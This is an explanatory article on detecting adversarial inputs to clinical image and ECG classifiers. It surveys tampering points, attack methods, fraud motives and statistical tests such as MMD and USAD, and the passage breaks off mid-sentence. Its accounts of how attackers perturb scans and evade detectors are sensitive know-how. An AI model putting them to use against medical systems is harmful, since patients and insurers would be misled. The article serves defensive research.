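# Statistical detection of adversarial inputs in clinical data

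## Adversarial inputs in medicine and the statistics used to find them

An adversarial input is a scan, signal or record that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In medicine, the model might look for a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray or an irregular rhythm in a heart trace. The alteration is usually very slight and often too small for a clinician to see. Statistical detection is one way to catch such inputs. A program compares the data arriving at the model with clean data, which nobody has manipulated, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

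Models of this kind are already in routine use. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use machine learning, about three quarters of them for radiology (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*). In England the National Health Service (NHS) takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, and half of its trusts have AI tools that help radiologists read them. The government plans to extend these tools to every trust by 2029 (*AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*).

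### Where an input can be altered

In a chest X-ray, a plate behind the patient records how much radiation has passed through the body. The machine turns this into a grid of grey values and saves it, with the patient's details, in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. The file travels over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the central store from which radiologists open their images. Connecting software sends a copy to the AI system, which resizes the image and passes it to the model. The model computes a probability of disease, which is sent back to the archive or used to move the case up or down the radiologist's list.

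Someone could tamper with the image at almost any of these steps, and even before the first. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, imagined an eye doctor who sticks a patterned patch on the lens of a retinal camera, altering every picture as it is taken. Once the image is stored, anyone who can write to the archive or to the connecting software can change its pixels. Mitra's team reviewed 15 FDA-authorised devices and identified the PACS server, which had a known vulnerability, as the way into a mammography tool called MammoScreen. Such flaws are still being found. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reported the recall of a widely used archive product that November. The last opportunity comes if a clinic sends the image to an insurer as proof that a treatment was necessary, because the clinic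 itself can alter the image without breaking into any system.

An electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity, often takes a less protected route. Electrodes on the skin pick up small voltages, and a portable monitor converts them to numbers and sends these by Bluetooth or a mobile network to software that labels the rhythm. For one such product, the CardioLogs ECG platform, Mitra and colleagues listed the monitor and both wireless links as possible entry points. Patients also tend to use these devices without continuous medical supervision. The team judged 11 of the 15 devices susceptible to false data, based on a manual review of each device's model, connections and known vulnerabilities rather than on observed attacks.

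### What counts as adversarial

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual formal definition. Let x be a clean input, y its correct label and f the model. An adversarial input is then

x̂ = x + δ, with f(x̂) ≠ y and d(x, x̂) ≤ ε,

where δ is the change that the attacker adds and d measures how far the altered input lies from the original. Most studies take d to be the largest change to any single pixel or measurement (mathematicians write this as the ℓ∞ norm). The perturbation size ε is the cap on that change. For images with 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, researchers often write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 4/255, a pixel at grey level 120 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124. Every pixel in the image may move that far at the same time, and this is where the power of the method comes from: each change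 is trivial, but tens of thousands of them all push the model the same way.

Attacks can work even when the cap on pixel changes is very low. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites analyses in which models correctly classified 25.6% of CT scans, 23.9% of mammograms and 6.4% of MRI scans at ε = 0.004, which is about one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

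Four attack methods recur in the detection experiments. All of them use the model's gradient, which measures how its error changes when each pixel changes slightly.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel once, by the full allowed amount, in whichever direction increases the error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces that single jump with a series of smaller ones and recalculates the direction each time.
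- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is much like BIM but usually starts from a random point within the allowed range, and it has become the standard strong attack.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack typically sets no cap in advance and searches for the smallest change that still produces the wrong output.

An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the model, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker may, for instance, prepare altered images on a similar model and hope they also work on the target model.

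The best-known demonstration in medicine is a set of 2018 experiments by Finlayson's group. The group trained three classifiers, for diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, collapsed lung on chest X-rays and melanoma on skin images, and attacked each with PGD at ε = 0.02. The chest X-ray model was right 94.9% of the time on clean images. Under the white-box attack its accuracy fell to 0%, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%. A black-box attack, prepared on a separately trained model of the same design, reduced accuracy to 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. The group also tested visible patches. A control patch made from an ordinary retinal photograph lowered accuracy on retinal images from 91.0% to 78.5%, while an adversarial patch lowered it to 0.3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the design of the pattern rather than from covering part of the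 image.

Instead of adding faint noise, an attacker might rotate a photograph of a mole to a particular angle, replace "back pain" with "lumbago" in a clinical note, or pick an unusual combination of billing codes. These are all evasion attacks, which target a finished model while it is in use. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) distinguishes them from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Poisoning has its own defences.

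### Who would attack, and whether anyone has

The same Harvard-led group gives the most developed account of motives, first in the 2018 paper and then, for a wider readership, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). The account starts with financial motives. One estimate put the cost of medical fraud in the United States at up to $272 billion in 2011, and many American providers already practise "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. If an insurer responded by requiring a melanoma classifier to confirm that a mole is malignant before it paid for surgery, a dishonest dermatologist could add noise to pictures of harmless moles so that the classifier labelled them malignant.

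A dermatologist who submits a picture of someone else's melanoma risks being caught, because medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints and an insurer could check the new image against the patient's earlier ones. Adding adversarial noise to the patient's own image leaves it identifiable as theirs. If the dermatologist also sticks to borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway, a human reviewer will have trouble proving that anything is wrong.

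Insurers have the opposite incentive. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic eye disease could perturb the images of mild cases so that fewer qualify. If a regulator let software measure tumours in a clinical trial, a drug company might perturb the scans taken after treatment. Some attackers could mean well. Finlayson and colleagues describe a physician who words a record so that an algorithm will approve opioids for a patient who needs them.

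In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) thought sabotage, the motive most people think of first, was unlikely. Researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, Finlayson pointed out, and few people seemed moved to do it. Others worry more. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports that Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno, speaking at a 2026 radiology congress, described a future extortionist who corrupts a small share of a hospital's images and sells the list of which ones to trust.

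As of late 2026, no adversarial attack on a clinical model in actual use appears to have been well documented. In 2019 Finlayson's group wrote that such attacks had yet to be found in health care, although cruder gaming of insurers' software was very common. Finlayson called the imaging scenarios hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used image-reading models for approvals. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,214 records of techniques used by hacking groups, malware and campaigns known to have targeted health care. They observed that threat models for clinical AI still rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

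AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* claims that an attacker perturbed several hundred chest X-rays at an NHS trust over about six weeks, and that the trust confirmed this in May 2026. But the report is unsigned, it names neither the trust nor the software vendor, and no other outlet seems to have carried the story, so it can't count as evidence. Still, the lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance. A successful attack would leave a normal-looking scan and a wrong answer, and medical models give some wrong answers even when no one has tampered with the scan.

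### From an image to a test

The most direct safeguard is a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that imaging equipment compute the hash at the moment of capture, so that investigators could later check whether anyone had changed the file. This requires secure storage and cooperation from everyone who handles the file, and it can't detect a patch on the lens, which alters the image before the hash is computed. A statistical detector can work with only the data that reach the model and a reference set of stored clean inputs.

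Detectors often compare features instead of raw pixels. Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, and the features are the numbers in the inner layers. Features in early layers respond to simple things such as edges, while those in later layers respond to larger patterns that helped the network tell diagnoses apart during training. In ResNet-50, the network design that Finlayson's group used, the last inner layer reduces an image to 2,048 numbers, and the output depends only on those numbers. An attack that changes the output must therefore change these features, however little it changes the pixels.

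Suppose a detector reduces the features of each chest X-ray to one suspicion score, and the hospital has the scores of 99 clean X-rays on file. A new X-ray scores higher than 96 of these and lower than 3. The null hypothesis is that the new X-ray comes from the same distribution as the clean ones. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least this high. Counting the new X-ray along with the stored ones, it is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If the hospital flags anything with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it flags this X-ray.

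With the cut-off of 0.05, the detector will flag about 5% of clean images in the long run, provided that new clean images resemble the stored ones. This share is the false-alarm rate. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the image has a 4% chance of being clean, because that chance also depends on how common attacks are.

To measure how well the detector catches attacks, researchers need both clean and adversarial images. Suppose they test it on 20 new clean X-rays and 5 adversarial ones. If it flags 1 of the clean X-rays, its false-alarm rate is 5%.

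| Adversarial image | Clean images with a lower score (of 20) | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | yes |
| B | 20 | yes |
| C | 20 | yes |
| D | 16 | no |
| E | 10 | no |

The detection rate, which statisticians call the power of the test, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. It depends on the cut-off. A looser one might also catch image D but would raise more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. There are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs, and the adversarial image has the higher score in 20 + 20 + 20 + 16 + 10 = 86 of them, so the AUC is 0.86. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Kulkarni and colleagues caution that the AUC can look too optimistic when one class is much rarer than the other.

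The same reasoning applies to groups of images as well as single ones. A detector can apply a two-sample test to a batch of recent inputs, called a query window. The null hypothesis is that the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution.

Statistical detection works only if adversarial inputs follow a different distribution from clean ones. If an attacker can produce inputs that fool the model and still follow the clean distribution, no test of this kind will find them.

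A detector's performance therefore depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker targets only the medical model, while an informed attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both. An attacker with white-box access to the medical model may still be unaware of the detector. The attacks that reduced Finlayson's chest X-ray classifier to 0% accuracy used full knowledge of the classifier but had no detector to evade, so a detection rate measured on such images would show only how well a detector works against an attacker who isn't trying to avoid it.

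## Testing a group of inputs against clean data

A detector can test a group of inputs together instead of judging each one as it arrives. One slightly odd chest X-ray is weak evidence of an attack because clean X-rays vary too, but fifty that are all slightly odd in the same way are much less likely to occur by chance. But an alarm applies to the whole group, so someone still has to find out which images caused it.

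### The two-sample test, step by step

A two-sample test needs a reference set, a query window and a test statistic, which is a single number that tends to grow as the two groups become less alike. Two groups of clean X-rays never match exactly, so the hospital also needs a threshold, the value beyond which chance is no longer a good explanation. For most useful statistics no simple formula gives this threshold. A permutation test estimates it from the data, in steps that Zhou, Tian and colleagues set out in *USAD* (2026):

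1. Compute the statistic for the reference set and the query window as they stand.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and deal them out into two new groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic for the new groups, and repeat the shuffling R times.
4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. If there are c of them, the p-value is (c + 1)/(R + 1).
5. Flag the window if the p-value is at or below the chosen level, usually 0.05.

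If the window is clean, every input comes from the same distribution, so the original grouping into "reference" and "query" is just another random split of the pool. Its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones, so it falls in the top 5% and causes a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This limit holds whichever statistic the hospital uses and however many shuffles it runs. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 shuffles and flagged a window when no more than 4 of them gave a value equal to or above the original, since (4 + 1)/(100 + 1) is just under 0.05.

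This guarantee holds only if new clean inputs follow the same distribution as the stored ones and the inputs are independent of one another. It covers only false alarms. How many attacks the test catches depends on the statistic. If attacks leave the statistic unchanged, the test will pass about 95% of attacked windows, the same rate as for clean windows.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most detectors of this kind have used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two data points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

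k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / w²),

which equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth w sets how quickly it falls. For reference inputs x₁, …, xₙ and query inputs y₁, …, yₘ, the standard estimate of the squared MMD is

MMD² = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / n(n − 1) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / m(m − 1) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / nm.

The test statistic is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the query window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both groups come from the same distribution, an input is about as similar to members of the other group as to members of its own, so the terms nearly cancel.

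For example, suppose a detector reduces each X-ray to one number. The five reference X-rays have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the two X-rays in the query window have the values 7 and 8. With w = 2, two values that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.779. The similarity drops to 0.368 at a difference of 2, 0.105 at 3, 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 5, and is practically zero beyond that.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Average similarity |
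|---|---|---|
| Two reference X-rays | 10 | 0.445 |
| The two query X-rays | 1 | 0.779 |
| One reference and one query X-ray | 10 | 0.062 |

The squared MMD is 0.445 + 0.779 − 2 × 0.062 = 1.10.

The hospital can find out whether 1.10 is large by pooling the seven numbers and regrouping them. There are only 21 ways to choose two of the seven as the query window, so it can try them all. Choosing 1 and 2 gives 0.76, the highest value apart from the original. Choosing 2 and 4, which lie among the other values, gives −0.12. (The true squared MMD cannot be negative, but an estimate from a few points can fall slightly below zero.) None of the 20 other groupings reaches 1.10, so the p-value is (0 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.048 and the hospital flags the window. With 50 reference and 50 query images there are about 10²⁹ possible groupings, so software tries a random sample of them.

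A Gaussian kernel in effect places a small bell-shaped bump over each point. Averaging the bumps within each group gives one curve per group, and MMD measures the distance between the two curves. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle the test will detect any difference given enough data. Much of the dispute over these detectors has been about how much data they need.

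The energy distance is a closely related measure that uses distances instead of similarities, so it has no bandwidth to choose. It is twice the average distance between the two groups, minus the average distance within each of them. For the seven X-rays, this is 2 × 4.5 − 2 − 1 = 6.

### Early success, including on blood samples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial inputs must differ in distribution from the data a model learned from, and that a two-sample test should therefore detect them. They tried an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel on three data sets: MNIST handwritten digits, Android apps that a model classified as harmless or malicious, and medical data. The test used the inputs themselves and needed no access to the model.

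The medical data were measurements of microRNAs, short RNA molecules whose levels in the blood can indicate cancer. Of the 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 came from breast cancer patients and the rest from controls without cancer. The researchers kept only the five measurements found most useful in the original study. A small neural network and a logistic regression each classified the samples with about 95% accuracy.

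Besides FGSM, the researchers used three other attacks. At each step, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes the single most influential measurement, so it alters only a few. Another attack targets support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary. The last targets decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of threshold questions, and it changes only what is needed to send the input down a different branch.

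The researchers repeated each test on 200 random draws and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests rejected the null hypothesis. On clean data, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as expected at the 0.05 significance level. The table gives the smallest number of adversarial inputs needed for confident detection.

| Attack | Digits | Android apps | MicroRNA |
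|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Support vector machine attack | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| Decision-tree attack | not detected | 50 | 50 |

It is encouraging that the test needed only 10 to 50 altered blood samples, but the alterations were large. JSMA changed three of the five measurements on average, and in a later experiment it fooled the logistic regression only about 40% of the time. For FGSM, the researchers scaled the changes to each measurement's natural variability and used a strength of 0.6, at which the logistic regression classified only 15.9% of the attacked samples correctly, compared with 87.4% at a strength of 0.2. An attacker who has to change much of a five-number record leaves a larger trace than one who shifts each pixel of an X-ray by a grey level or two. Five numbers per sample are also easier to compare than thousands of pixels.

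The failure on digits shows that the test can miss a very small alteration. The decision-tree attack changed, on average, one pixel out of 784. In groups of 1,000 images, the MMD from the training digits was 130.85 for ordinary test digits and 130.71 for digits altered by this attack, on the scale that Grosse and colleagues used. The energy distances were also close, at 0.105 for ordinary digits and 0.100 for altered ones. By contrast, FGSM at its stronger setting raised the MMD to 213.97 and the energy distance to 0.603.

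Grouping the inputs by class solved this problem. If changing one pixel makes a decision tree read a handwritten 3 as an 8, the image looks unremarkable among digits in general but is an outlier among 8s. When the researchers compared altered digits only with training digits of the class the model had assigned to them, 50 images were enough to detect the decision-tree attack. The number needed for JSMA on digits fell from 100 to 50, and on the microRNA data ten samples were enough for every attack tested. Comparing the altered digits with their true class still missed the decision-tree attack entirely, but a defender would know only the assigned class anyway. Detection takes longer with this method because the defender must collect a separate set of inputs for each class. If a model sorts scans into ten diagnoses and each needs 50 images, the hospital may have to gather 500 or more.

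Grosse and colleagues also tested digits that they had blurred or mirrored rather than attacked. Blurring raised the energy distance to 1.021, well above the value for any of the attacks, and mirroring raised it to 0.306, about the same as a weak FGSM attack. A large statistic therefore shows only that the images differ from the clean data, and blurred scanner images could also produce one.

### A stronger attack

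In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) repeated the MMD test with the same approximation. They first confirmed that the test accepted clean images as clean. Then they replaced the earlier attacks with the Carlini-Wagner attack, set to produce a chosen wrong label.

With sets of 100 images, evidently of handwritten digits, the test did not reject the null hypothesis. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, the test failed even with 10,000 adversarial images, the entire test set. The attacker in these experiments did not know about the detector.

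The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference. At the stronger setting that Grosse and colleagues used, FGSM changes each of a digit's 784 pixels by up to 0.275 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The straight-line distance between the original and altered digits, taken over all pixels, can therefore reach 0.275 × √784 = 7.7. The Carlini-Wagner attack moved digits an average of only 2.05 by the same measure. Carlini and Wagner regarded MMD as one of the most powerful tests for data with many dimensions, and concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial inputs without significant modification.

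### Repairing the test

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) supplied such modifications in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They reran the original test on CIFAR-10 and also found it failed, but they attributed the failure to three faults in how earlier researchers had used MMD.

The first was the kernel. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives every pixel equal weight, so two photographs of the same truck in different light can count as very different, while a clean photograph and its adversarial copy count as almost identical. Gao's group instead computed similarity mainly from the features in the model's last inner layer. Their kernel is

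k(a, b) = [(1 − c) · s(a, b) + c] · q(a, b),

where s compares the features of two images, q compares the images themselves, and c is a number between 0 and 1. Keeping some weight on the images ensures that the MMD is still zero only for identical distributions.

The kernel also has settings, c and the bandwidths of s and q, which earlier work had not tuned to find attacks. A good setting makes the MMD large compared with its random variation from sample to sample. Gao and colleagues therefore split the data in two. They used one part to find the settings that maximise the ratio of squared MMD to its standard deviation, and ran the test on the other part. Tuning and testing on the same data would cause more false alarms, because the settings would have been chosen to bring out differences in that data. The split leaves less of each window for the test, which matters most when the window is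 small.

The remaining fault was the assumption that the inputs are independent. An attacker may make several adversarial versions of one image. A permutation test treats four versions of one photograph as four separate pieces of evidence, although they contain little more information than one. Gao's group built one dependent data set by attacking each photograph four times and another by attacking the model's training images. At the largest perturbation size, a standard measure of dependence was 13% to 14% higher in these sets than in clean data. When both groups of images came from the same dependent data, so there was no real difference to find, the ordinary test still rejected the null hypothesis more than 5% of the time.

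The researchers replaced the shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights. These weights change slowly along the sequence of inputs, so neighbouring inputs receive similar weights. The simulated statistics therefore preserve the dependence between inputs, and the false-alarm rate in these experiments returned to normal. Dependence matters even without an attack, because clean medical data are often dependent too, as with 50 slices from one patient's CT scan.

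With sets of 500 images and ε = 8/255, the repaired test had the highest detection rate against each of six attacks, out of all the tests compared. The attacks included FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and Square, a black-box attack that does not use the model's gradient. The test also worked when the features came from a different network from the one under attack. But when MMD used measures from two single-input detectors as its features, the tests flagged clean data far more than 5% of the time.

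Gao's group also tried an attacker who knew about the test and used PGD to fool the classifier and reduce the MMD at the same time. The test still detected the resulting images, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% when the attacker ignored the test. The attacker could target only a version of the test with fixed settings, because the full version retunes its kernel on each batch of data.

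### Small windows and changes in spread

A test that needs hundreds of images may detect an attack only after the harm is done. Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly MMD loses power as the window shrinks. MMD on features detected 91% of attacked windows of 100 images, 78% of windows of 50 and 59% of windows of 20. Every image in these windows was adversarial, which is the most favorable case for the test.

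They trace the weakness to how MMD behaves in small samples. In theory it detects any difference between two distributions, but in a small sample it responds mostly to a shift in the average position of the data and much less to a change in their spread. In the earlier X-ray example, the reference values were 1 to 5, and a window with the values 7 and 8 gave a squared MMD of 1.10. If the window instead contains two X-rays that both have the value 3, they sit in the middle of the reference set but have no spread, and the squared MMD is only 0.13.

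Attacks can change the spread of a model's features without moving their average far. Zhou and colleagues plotted batches of clean and adversarial photographs and found that their variances clearly differed, while their MMD values largely overlapped. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), therefore replaces MMD with two other statistics.

**Variance discrepancy** compares how widely the features spread within each group. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between its members. Call this V. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference

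VD = (V of the reference set − V of the query window)².

In the example, the reference set has V = 1 − 0.445 = 0.555. The window with 7 and 8 has V = 1 − 0.779 = 0.221, so its variance discrepancy is 0.11. The window with two 3s has V = 0, so its variance discrepancy is 0.31. The window with 7 and 8 is much more unusual by MMD, but the window with two 3s is more unusual by variance discrepancy.

**Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** (PCD) measures how steadily the model responds to each input when noise is added. Adversarial inputs often lie near a decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another, so a little random noise may disturb their features more than those of a clean input. The detector makes 200 copies of each image and adds random noise to each copy, with a standard deviation of one grey level. It runs the copies through the model and computes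 a covariance matrix for each image, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. It then compares the matrices from the query window with those from the reference set, using the same three-part formula as MMD.

To check that the statistics measure different things, Zhou and colleagues built an artificial problem with two measurements and a straight decision boundary. When they widened the spread of the query points but kept them at a fixed distance from the boundary, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they kept the spread fixed and moved the points closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.50 to 0.02, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed at about 0.003.

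USAD combines VD and PCD into one number. Before testing, it repeatedly draws pairs of groups from clean data and computes both statistics for each pair. The covariance matrix of the results, Σ, describes how much each statistic normally varies and how far the two rise and fall together. The combined statistic is tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t, where t is the pair (VD, PCD). A value counts for more if it is large compared with its normal variation in clean data, and the two count for less together if they repeat the same information. The permutation test then sets the threshold as before.

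The main experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-18 classifier. The next table gives the detection rates for windows in which PGD had altered every image, with ε = 4/255. The false-alarm level was 5%, and each figure is an average over 1,000 repetitions.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test of Gao and colleagues | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
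| Best combination of MMD kernels | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten images were enough for USAD, and VD did just as well without PCD. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. With windows of 50 images, USAD caught all the windows altered by AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four strong attacks, at ε = 2/255, but only 30% at ε = 1/255. AutoAttack changes the spread of the features less than cruder methods do. At ε = 1/255, VD alone caught 26% of the windows altered by AutoAttack and 79% of those altered by FGSM. Adding MMD to the combination did not help. At ε = 1/255, it lowered USAD's detection rate against PGD from 77% to 61%, because MMD contributed little signal but still added noise.

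All of these results come from everyday photographs and some video, not from clinical data. Besides CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues used ImageNet, a large set of photographs of objects and animals, and 65 short clips of people applying make-up or practising archery. USAD detected 81.5% of the attacks in the clips. Chest X-rays resemble one another far more than trucks resemble aeroplanes. That might make a change in spread easier to see, but a diagnosis may also depend on finer differences between features. These experiments don't show which effect would matter more in a hospital.

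### Mixed windows, informed attackers and harmless changes

An attacker has no reason to fill a window with adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues diluted windows of 50 with clean photographs, again at ε = 4/255. With 60% clean images, USAD flagged 90% of the windows, while the test of Gao and colleagues flagged 20%. With 80% clean images, USAD flagged 35% and Gao's test flagged 5%, no better than its false-alarm level, while VD alone flagged 78%. When every image was clean, USAD flagged 4%, within its guaranteed false-alarm limit. When only 1% or 2% of the images were adversarial, every test had little power, even in windows of 1,000.

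Despite these figures, a hospital may have reason to use PCD as well as VD, because an attacker may know about the detector. PCD is slow because of the 200 noisy copies. On ImageNet photographs, VD took 0.015 seconds per window and USAD took 0.77 seconds. To test an informed attacker, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector, and used PGD to increase the classifier's error while reducing the detector's statistic.

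| Test | Unaware attacker, 10 images | Informed attacker, 10 images | Informed attacker, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| PCD alone | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The attacker could restore the normal spread of the features fairly easily. Making the features respond steadily to noise was harder, probably because an image that has barely crossed a decision boundary is still close to it. The combined test withstood the attack better than either of its parts alone.

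The 82% figure may be an upper estimate. The iterative attacks in these experiments ran for only five steps, and a determined attacker can run hundreds. The attack also combined its two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, by simply subtracting the detector's statistic from the classifier's error. Carlini and Wagner had warned that the most obvious way of combining these aims often makes a defence look stronger than it is, so an attacker who balanced them more carefully might do better.

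The test also cannot distinguish an attack from any other change that affects the same statistics. A new camera, for example, can make the null hypothesis false. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tried USAD on one harmless shift. The harmless and adversarial batches remained highly separable by their VD and PCD values, but this doesn't mean that the harmless batches would pass the test. The permutation threshold separates clean data like the reference set from everything else. To separate harmless changes from attacks, a hospital would need another threshold, and examples of harmless changes to set it.

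USAD also requires access to the model's inner features. The company that built the model has this access, but a hospital that bought it as a sealed product may not. The original test by Grosse and colleagues uses only the inputs, but it failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Zhou and colleagues show how to divide VD and PCD into a contribution from each input, so when a window triggers an alarm, staff could start by examining the images that contributed most. However, the 5% limit on false alarms applies to the window as a whole, not to individual images.

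## Scoring a single input

A two-sample test cannot show which image in a window caused an alarm. MMD, for instance, does not depend on the order of the images, and one heavily altered X-ray can raise it as much as several slightly altered ones. To hold back one scan and let the other 49 through, a hospital needs a score for each scan. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the window test to raise the alarm and then a single-input detector to find the images to remove.

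Most scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of clean inputs. Others measure how easily the model's answer changes when random noise disturbs the input or the network.

### Kernel density

If a model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia and is right, the X-ray's features should resemble those of many clean pneumonia X-rays. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured this resemblance with a kernel density. The calculation needs the image's features φ(x) from the last inner layer, the label t that the model assigned, and the set Xₜ of clean training images with that label:

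KD(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

Here |Xₜ| is the number of images in the set and σ is the bandwidth. The score is the average Gaussian similarity between the new image and the stored ones, and a low score is suspicious. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) prints the formula without the minus sign. Read literally, that version would give the highest density to the most distant images.

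In the earlier X-ray example, the clean values were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the bandwidth was 2. A new X-ray with the value 3 has a density of 0.66, while the values 7 and 8 have densities of 0.10 and 0.025. The average of the last two densities, 0.062, was the similarity between the two groups in the MMD calculation. MMD therefore includes each image's density only as part of an average.

The bandwidth σ can be too small or too large. With σ = 0.2, a clean X-ray with the value 2.5 would have a density of only 0.0008, because it falls in the gap between 2 and 3. With σ = 20, the values 3 and 8 would have nearly the same score, 0.995 and 0.935. The best bandwidth also varies with the kind of image. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) chose 3.79 for handwritten digits, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 1.0 for SVHN, a collection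 of photographed house numbers.

Feinman and colleagues followed the BIM attack step by step on a few digits. The density among images of the true class fell, the density among images of the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the model changed its label. Kernel density works best when the altered image's features have moved away from its own class but not quite reached the other. If they end up very close to those of clean images of the wrong class, the density looks normal. A score based on instability can still detect the image if it is near the decision boundary, but if it is well away from the boundary, neither kind of score is likely to help.

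### Distance from the centre of the clean data

Kernel density compares each new image with every stored image of a class. A detector can instead summarise the clean features by their average and their covariance matrix, and measure distance from that summary. Li and Zhu, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, fitted a single Gaussian (a multivariate normal distribution) to clean chest X-rays, with d = 1,024 features per image. For an image with features y, the score is the log density

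log p(y) = −½ [(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) + log |Σ| + d log 2π],

where μ is the average of the clean features and Σ is their covariance matrix. Li and Zhu used logarithms because, with so many features, the density itself is so close to zero that a computer may round it to zero. They also added a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, which keeps the matrix stable enough to invert. A low log density is suspicious, and they set the threshold so that 95% of the clean training images passed. (The printed formula leaves out a logarithm in the log |Σ| term. That term is the same for every image, so the slip does not change their ranking.)

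Only the first term in the brackets, the squared Mahalanobis distance, depends on the image. This distance takes into account how features normally vary together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One X-ray has the values (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). Both are a straight-line distance of 1.4 from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20. Neither of the second X-ray's values is unusual by itself, but the combination is very unusual because these two features almost always rise and fall together.

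The method assumes that clean features form a single cluster. Li and Zhu argue that this is reasonable for medical images, which radiographers take with standard positioning and exposure, and their plot of clean chest X-rays looked like one cluster. If the clean values instead clustered around 0 and 10, the fitted Gaussian would be centred on 5, and an X-ray with the value 5 would get the best score even though it is unlike any clean image.

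Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by giving each class its own centre, μ꜀. Their score is in effect the distance to the nearest one,

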